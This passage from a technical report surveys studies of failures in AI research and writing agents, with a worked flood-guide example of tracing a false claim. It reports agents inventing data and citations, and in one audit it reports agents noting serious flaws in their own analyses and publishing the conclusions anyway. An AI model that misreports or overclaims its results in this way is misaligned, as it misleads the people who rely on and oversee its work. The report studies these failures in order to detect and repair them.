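Some developers report much higher agreement. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), people approved 97.5 per cent of a judge's individual scores, but they saw the judge's score and reasons first. It is easier to accept a plausible reason than to reach the same score alone. *Mind2Report* gives an agreement rate of 0.94 for a judge of its own system's reports. Agreement also varies widely between judges. On one set of financial reports in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, GPT-5 agreed with the human graders 75 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 30 per cent.

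Low agreement isn't always the judge's fault, because experts disagree with each other too. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports, and two experts chose the same report 58 per cent of the time. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time. If each expert independently picks the better report with probability $p$, two experts agree with probability

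$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This equals 0.58 when $p = 0.7$. On that assumption, even a perfect judge would agree with an individual expert only 70 per cent of the time, so the judge's 68 per cent is close to the maximum. But the experiment had only ten pairs, and the 95 per cent interval for the judge runs from 54 to 80 per cent. If the result holds more widely, a model judge's opinion on which of two guides is better is about as good as one more expert's, which is weak evidence.

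### Invented claims in documents built from sources

When a document draws on sources, the most common serious fault is a claim that no source supports. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by a team at the phone maker OPPO, classified the failures in about 1,000 reports from research agents to build the Deep Research Failure Taxonomy (DEFT).

Five models from different companies read the records and named the failures in them. The team merged similar names into 51 concepts. Three experts then labelled samples of the records, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions over three rounds, which left 14 types of failure. The team then examined 36 more records from two other agents and found no new type.

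| Failure | Share of failures | What it could look like in the flood guide |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 18.95% | A council helpline that doesn't exist |
| Too little outside information | 16.30% | Nobody opened the bus timetable |
| Shallow analysis | 11.09% | Section 3 defines insurance terms but doesn't say which policy a tenant needs |
| Departure from the specification | 10.73% | Section 5 has no time estimates |
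| Misunderstood request | 10.55% | The guide addresses the council |
| No verification | 8.72% | Two flood maps disagree, and the text follows the first |
| Eight other types | 23.66% | Repetition, poor structure, a plan that never changes |

These percentages are shares of all failures, so the 19 per cent for invented content is not the share of reports that contained it. Experts and a model agreed well when sorting failures into three broad groups (reasoning, retrieval and generation), but the team doesn't report their agreement on the 14 types. Most of the agents date from 2025.

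Reports with invented content also tended to have poor searches, so the way to fix a false sentence in a draft may be to search better or to let the model leave a blank.

### Claims traced through whole research runs

A finished report doesn't show when an invented claim entered the work. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, therefore checked the plans and interim summaries of six research agents as well as their reports. They distinguished four kinds of hallucination:

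- **Grounding:** a claim has no support, or cites the wrong source.
- **Noise:** the agent finds important evidence and doesn't use it.
- **Intent:** the plan departs from the request or ignores part of it.
- **Propagation:** a later step builds on an earlier false claim.

A program checked grounding by comparing each claim in a report with the documents cited for it. If they didn't support the claim, the program searched everything else the agent had retrieved. It labelled the claim as wrongly cited if it found support there, and as fabricated otherwise. The label determines whether to replace the link or remove the claim. The method was right 95.2 and 87.3 per cent of the time on two standard fact-checking tests.

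| Agent | Fabricated claims | Wrong citations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% |

The rates are high partly because Zhan and colleagues chose most of the 100 questions from ones on which two other agents had hallucinated, and because a quarter of the questions had no answer. The similar totals for the first four agents are still informative, because agents that invented less tended to cite the wrong source more. A builder who measures only one of these errors could therefore pick the wrong agent.

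Among the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2 to 1.8 per cent of planned steps followed directly from a false claim. Errors that led to others often arose early; for Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 per cent of them arose in the first third of the run.

The agents also relied heavily on what they found first, and more often overlooked evidence that appeared in only a few places. Among equally relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84 per cent of the small groups and 74 per cent of the large ones. In research for the flood guide, ten websites might recommend the coast road, while its closure at high tide might appear in only one council notice. An agent could easily retrieve the notice and leave it out.

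The unanswerable questions tested something similar to leaving marked blanks in the flood guide. Gemini never recognised that a question had no answer. Salesforce's agent recognised 80 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but it also failed every answerable one. A builder who rewards a chain for leaving blanks should therefore also check that it fills in the facts the emergency plan does contain.

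### Equal scores with different causes

Agents with similar overall results can need different repairs. Asthana and colleagues gave three agents 70 consulting tasks, each with two to four files. Some files contained deliberate traps, such as a footnote that contradicted the main text or two tables in different units.

| Result | o3-deep-research | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
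| Reports accepted | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Yes-or-no checks passed | 60.2% | 48.6% | 58.2% |
| Reports with a zero on any criterion | 10.0% | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Tasks with invented data | 17 | 48 | 16 |
| Tasks with arithmetic errors that spread | 37 | 38 | 21 |
| Tasks where the agent didn't read the files | 3 | 27 | 4 |
| Tasks with a technical failure | 7 | 4 | 11 |

The agents' acceptance rates are too close to tell them apart, but the causes of failure differ. Claude often invented data and failed to read the files, so the first thing to check would be how the harness delivers the files. The most frequent problem for o3 was arithmetic, which a program could do instead. Gemini had the most technical failures, including crashes while producing word-processor files.

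Seven of o3's reports had at least one zero, and each of the five criteria had seven zeros, so those seven reports scored zero on every criterion. They may have been runs that broke down completely.

The last four rows are the least reliable, because a model assigned those labels from the experts' comments, and a simpler program given the same task often assigned different ones. One expert scored each report and a second reviewed the scores, so the scores don't show how closely two experts working independently would have agreed.

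In one task, Claude was supposed to use only the supplied files on delivery riders in India, but it cited a data sheet for an electronic component and two programming questions about reading spreadsheet files. All the links worked, so a program that checks only whether a web address exists would have passed them. A citation check has to compare each cited page with the claim it is meant to support.

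### Flaws that agents find and leave in

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reports an audit of 800 research runs. Eight combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, each attempted 100 tasks based on published science. For each task, the agent planned a study, ran it, wrote it up and reviewed its own report. Experts developed a list of 45 failure patterns from the runs, and a judging agent found 12,712 instances of them, or about 16 per run.

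In the most frequent pattern, found in 82.5 per cent of the analyses, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down and reported the conclusion anyway. In one run, an agent compared a simple method for forecasting a building's energy use with a neural network, and reported in the abstract that the simple method was 22.4 per cent better. The neural network had barely learned anything, and in its own review the agent called the network "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "uninterpretable". The agent neither retrained the network nor removed the claim, though either would have fixed the paper.

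The judging agent could open the code, data and logs of each run. Its labels matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that read only the transcript scored 0.53. Many false claims look fine until someone compares them with the underlying files, so a chain should keep its searches, drafts and reviews after the document is finished.

The 82.5 per cent figure needs some caution. It comes from the judging agent, and the pattern belongs to a group that Fei and colleagues treat as less certain because it requires more judgement. Each combination also ran each task only once.

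Fei and colleagues conclude that the models can't check their work and act on the result, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. But six of the eight used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness, so the audit can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Nothing in the set-up forced an agent to act on its review. A harness that withholds a document until someone resolves every serious fault might prevent much of the problem, but nobody has tested this on the same tasks.

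The audit also found invented results in 3 of the 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 with Qwen3.7-Max, but conclusions that went beyond the evidence were about equally common in every system. This suggests that, with a stronger model, a reviewer of the flood guide may find few invented helplines but still find a sentence such as "The Church Hill road stays dry" where the emergency plan says only that it was dry in the last flood.

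### MAST and the newer lists

MAST (Cemri et al., 2025) is an earlier list of failures in multi-agent systems. These failures include agents ignoring each other's input, withholding information, stopping too early and approving wrong results. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of failures from an early version of MAST.

| | MAST | DEFT | Fei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
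| Material | More than 200 records from 7 systems, mostly coding and mathematics | About 1,000 research reports | 800 research runs with all their files |
| Failure types | 14 | 14 | 45 |
| Largest group | Specification, 42% | Generation, 39% | Shortcuts and overclaiming, 34% |
| Other groups | Coordination between agents, 37%; verification, 21% | Retrieval, 33%; reasoning, 28% | Claims that don't match the evidence, 31%; shallow thinking, 28%; engineering, 8% |

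The percentages can't show which problem is most common overall, because each list divides failures differently. The lists also aren't fully independent, since the DEFT team gave its models some starting concepts from MAST. All three lists include failures of checking.

MAST has no type for an invented fact, so a false helpline number would fit only indirectly, as a failure of verification. It is more useful for hand-off problems, such as a revision call that ignores its review. Some of its types don't apply to a fixed chain. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps require a shared process, and don't arise when each agent has its own context. In the flood guide's chain, the equivalent of lost history is a missing entry in the state file.

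### Finding the faulty step from a record

Naming the type of failure is easier than finding the step that caused it. The usual target is the decisive error, which *DCFA* (2026) defines as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked current models to find it in the records of failed runs:

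| Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right agent, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 82% |

The short runs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29, which is about the number of calls in the flood guide's chain. The models were much better at identifying the agent at fault than the step, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same with every method it compared. In a writing chain, a model might correctly blame the revision calls but pick the wrong one of the eight.

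A model's internal activity can indicate which step went wrong even when its answers don't. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, as it read the short runs. The classifier found the right step 48 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were right 14 per cent of the time at best. This method requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send requests can't use it.

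Some of the disagreement can't be resolved, because more than one step can be at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models did well when the researchers accepted more than one reasonable answer and asked each model several times. People also find it hard to agree. The three experts in the audit by Fei and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.85 on the types of failure only after five rounds of labelling and revising the definitions.

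*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that records of failed runs often end without an error message, and that model judges given the same information disagree about the exact cause.

A model's answers about which stage is at fault are more dependable over many runs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the study that introduced the task, three methods were unreliable on single runs, but all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. A builder with 50 finished guides can therefore ask a model which stage causes the most faults. For one fault in one guide, it is better to treat the model's answer as a suggestion and test it.

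### How to trace a fault

A chain has an advantage over most of these experiments, because it can save the input and output of every call and run any call again. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes methods that work this way, including one that replays failed runs with a correction. The same idea gives a procedure for documents:

1. Write down the false claim and the passage in a source that contradicts it.
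2. Go through the saved files in order and find the first one that makes the claim, in any wording.
3. Read everything that went into the call that wrote that file. Look for an error, a missing fact or an instruction that could have caused the claim.
4. Run that call ten times with its original input, and count how often the false claim returns.
5. Change one thing in the input and run the call ten more times.
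6. If the claim disappears, run the later stages again and check the finished text.

The repeated runs are needed because the error can be absent by chance. Suppose the original input produces the false claim 40 per cent of the time. After a change that has no effect, the probability that three runs are all free of the error is $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$. For ten runs, it is only $0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$.

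Changing several things at once would hide which change mattered, as with the parts of Anthropic's harness. If the call is an agent that searches the web, the harness should also save the pages the agent found and supply the same ones each time, because different search results could make the fault appear or disappear.

### A false flood depth

Suppose section 4 of the finished guide says, "The water has never been deeper than 0.6 metres, so anything on a shelf at 1 metre is safe." But the emergency plan gives a depth of 1.6 metres for the flood of 1998, so a reader who follows the advice could lose everything on that shelf.

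The saved files show how the claim developed:

| File | What it says |
|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 1.6 metres in 1998, 0.6 metres in 2014 |
| Draft of section 1 (call 3) | Both depths, with the right years |
| Review of section 1 (call 4) | "Too many figures. Keep only the latest flood." |
| Revised section 1 (call 5) | "In 2014 the water was 0.6 metres deep." |
| Note for the state file (call 5) | "Deepest flood on record: 0.6 metres." |
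| Draft of section 4 (call 12) | "The water has never been deeper than 0.6 metres." |

A search for "0.6" leads to the emergency plan, where the figure is correct. The false claim, that 0.6 metres is the record, first appears in the note from call 5. The call that drafted section 4 used that note, so improving the prompt for section 4 would not fix the stage at fault.

Call 5 received the draft, the review and the earlier notes, but not the emergency plan. Two things could have caused the error: the reviewer's request to remove the older flood, and the freedom to summarise without quoting. The builder tests them separately, with these invented results:

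| Change to call 5 | False notes in ten runs |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| The review no longer asks for the older flood to go | 0 |
| Each note must quote the sentence it summarises | 0 |

Either change prevents the error. The review is at fault under the definition of a decisive error because it came first. But the request for fewer figures was reasonable, and later reviews will include similar requests. The rule about quotations is the better repair because it protects every note, including those on other subjects.

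The builder should also find out why the review of section 4 didn't catch the mistake. Guidepost 2 requires places, routes, times and phone numbers to match the emergency plan, but it doesn't cover depths. The person who asked for the guide can extend the guidepost to every figure. The harness can then correct the note and send back the other sections that received it.

At Claude Fable 5's prices, the 30 test runs cost about $4, more than the $2.80 it cost to write the original guide. Correcting the sentence by hand makes more sense for a single harmless slip. Tracing is worth the money when the fault is dangerous, keeps coming back or could affect other documents from the same chain.

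### Where to look first

For each common symptom, the table below lists the stage to check first. These are guesses based on the failures described in this report. No study has measured how often they are right, so each one needs a test.

| Symptom in the finished text | Stage to check first | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The whole guide suits the wrong readers | Goal statement | A guess about the readers that nobody confirmed |
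| Early sections suit the readers, later ones don't | Hand-off | A summary that dropped part of the goal |
| An important topic is missing everywhere | Outline | A source that the planning call never received |
| A fact appears in no source | Research, then drafting | A missing fact and no permission to leave a blank |
| A true claim cites the wrong page | Drafting | Citations added after the text was written |
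| Two sections contradict each other | State file | A missing or false entry |
| An exception from the first draft has gone | Revision | An instruction to shorten or simplify |
| A fault in the review is still in the text | Harness | A review that no later call has to act on |
| Every section uses the same kind of example | Outline and state file | A sample that later calls copied |
| Sentences are long and full of qualifications | Stopping rule | Too many rounds of review |
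| The last sections are much too short | Drafting | A context close to its limit |
| The score is high but readers can't follow the advice | Evaluator | Criteria that reward style or length |
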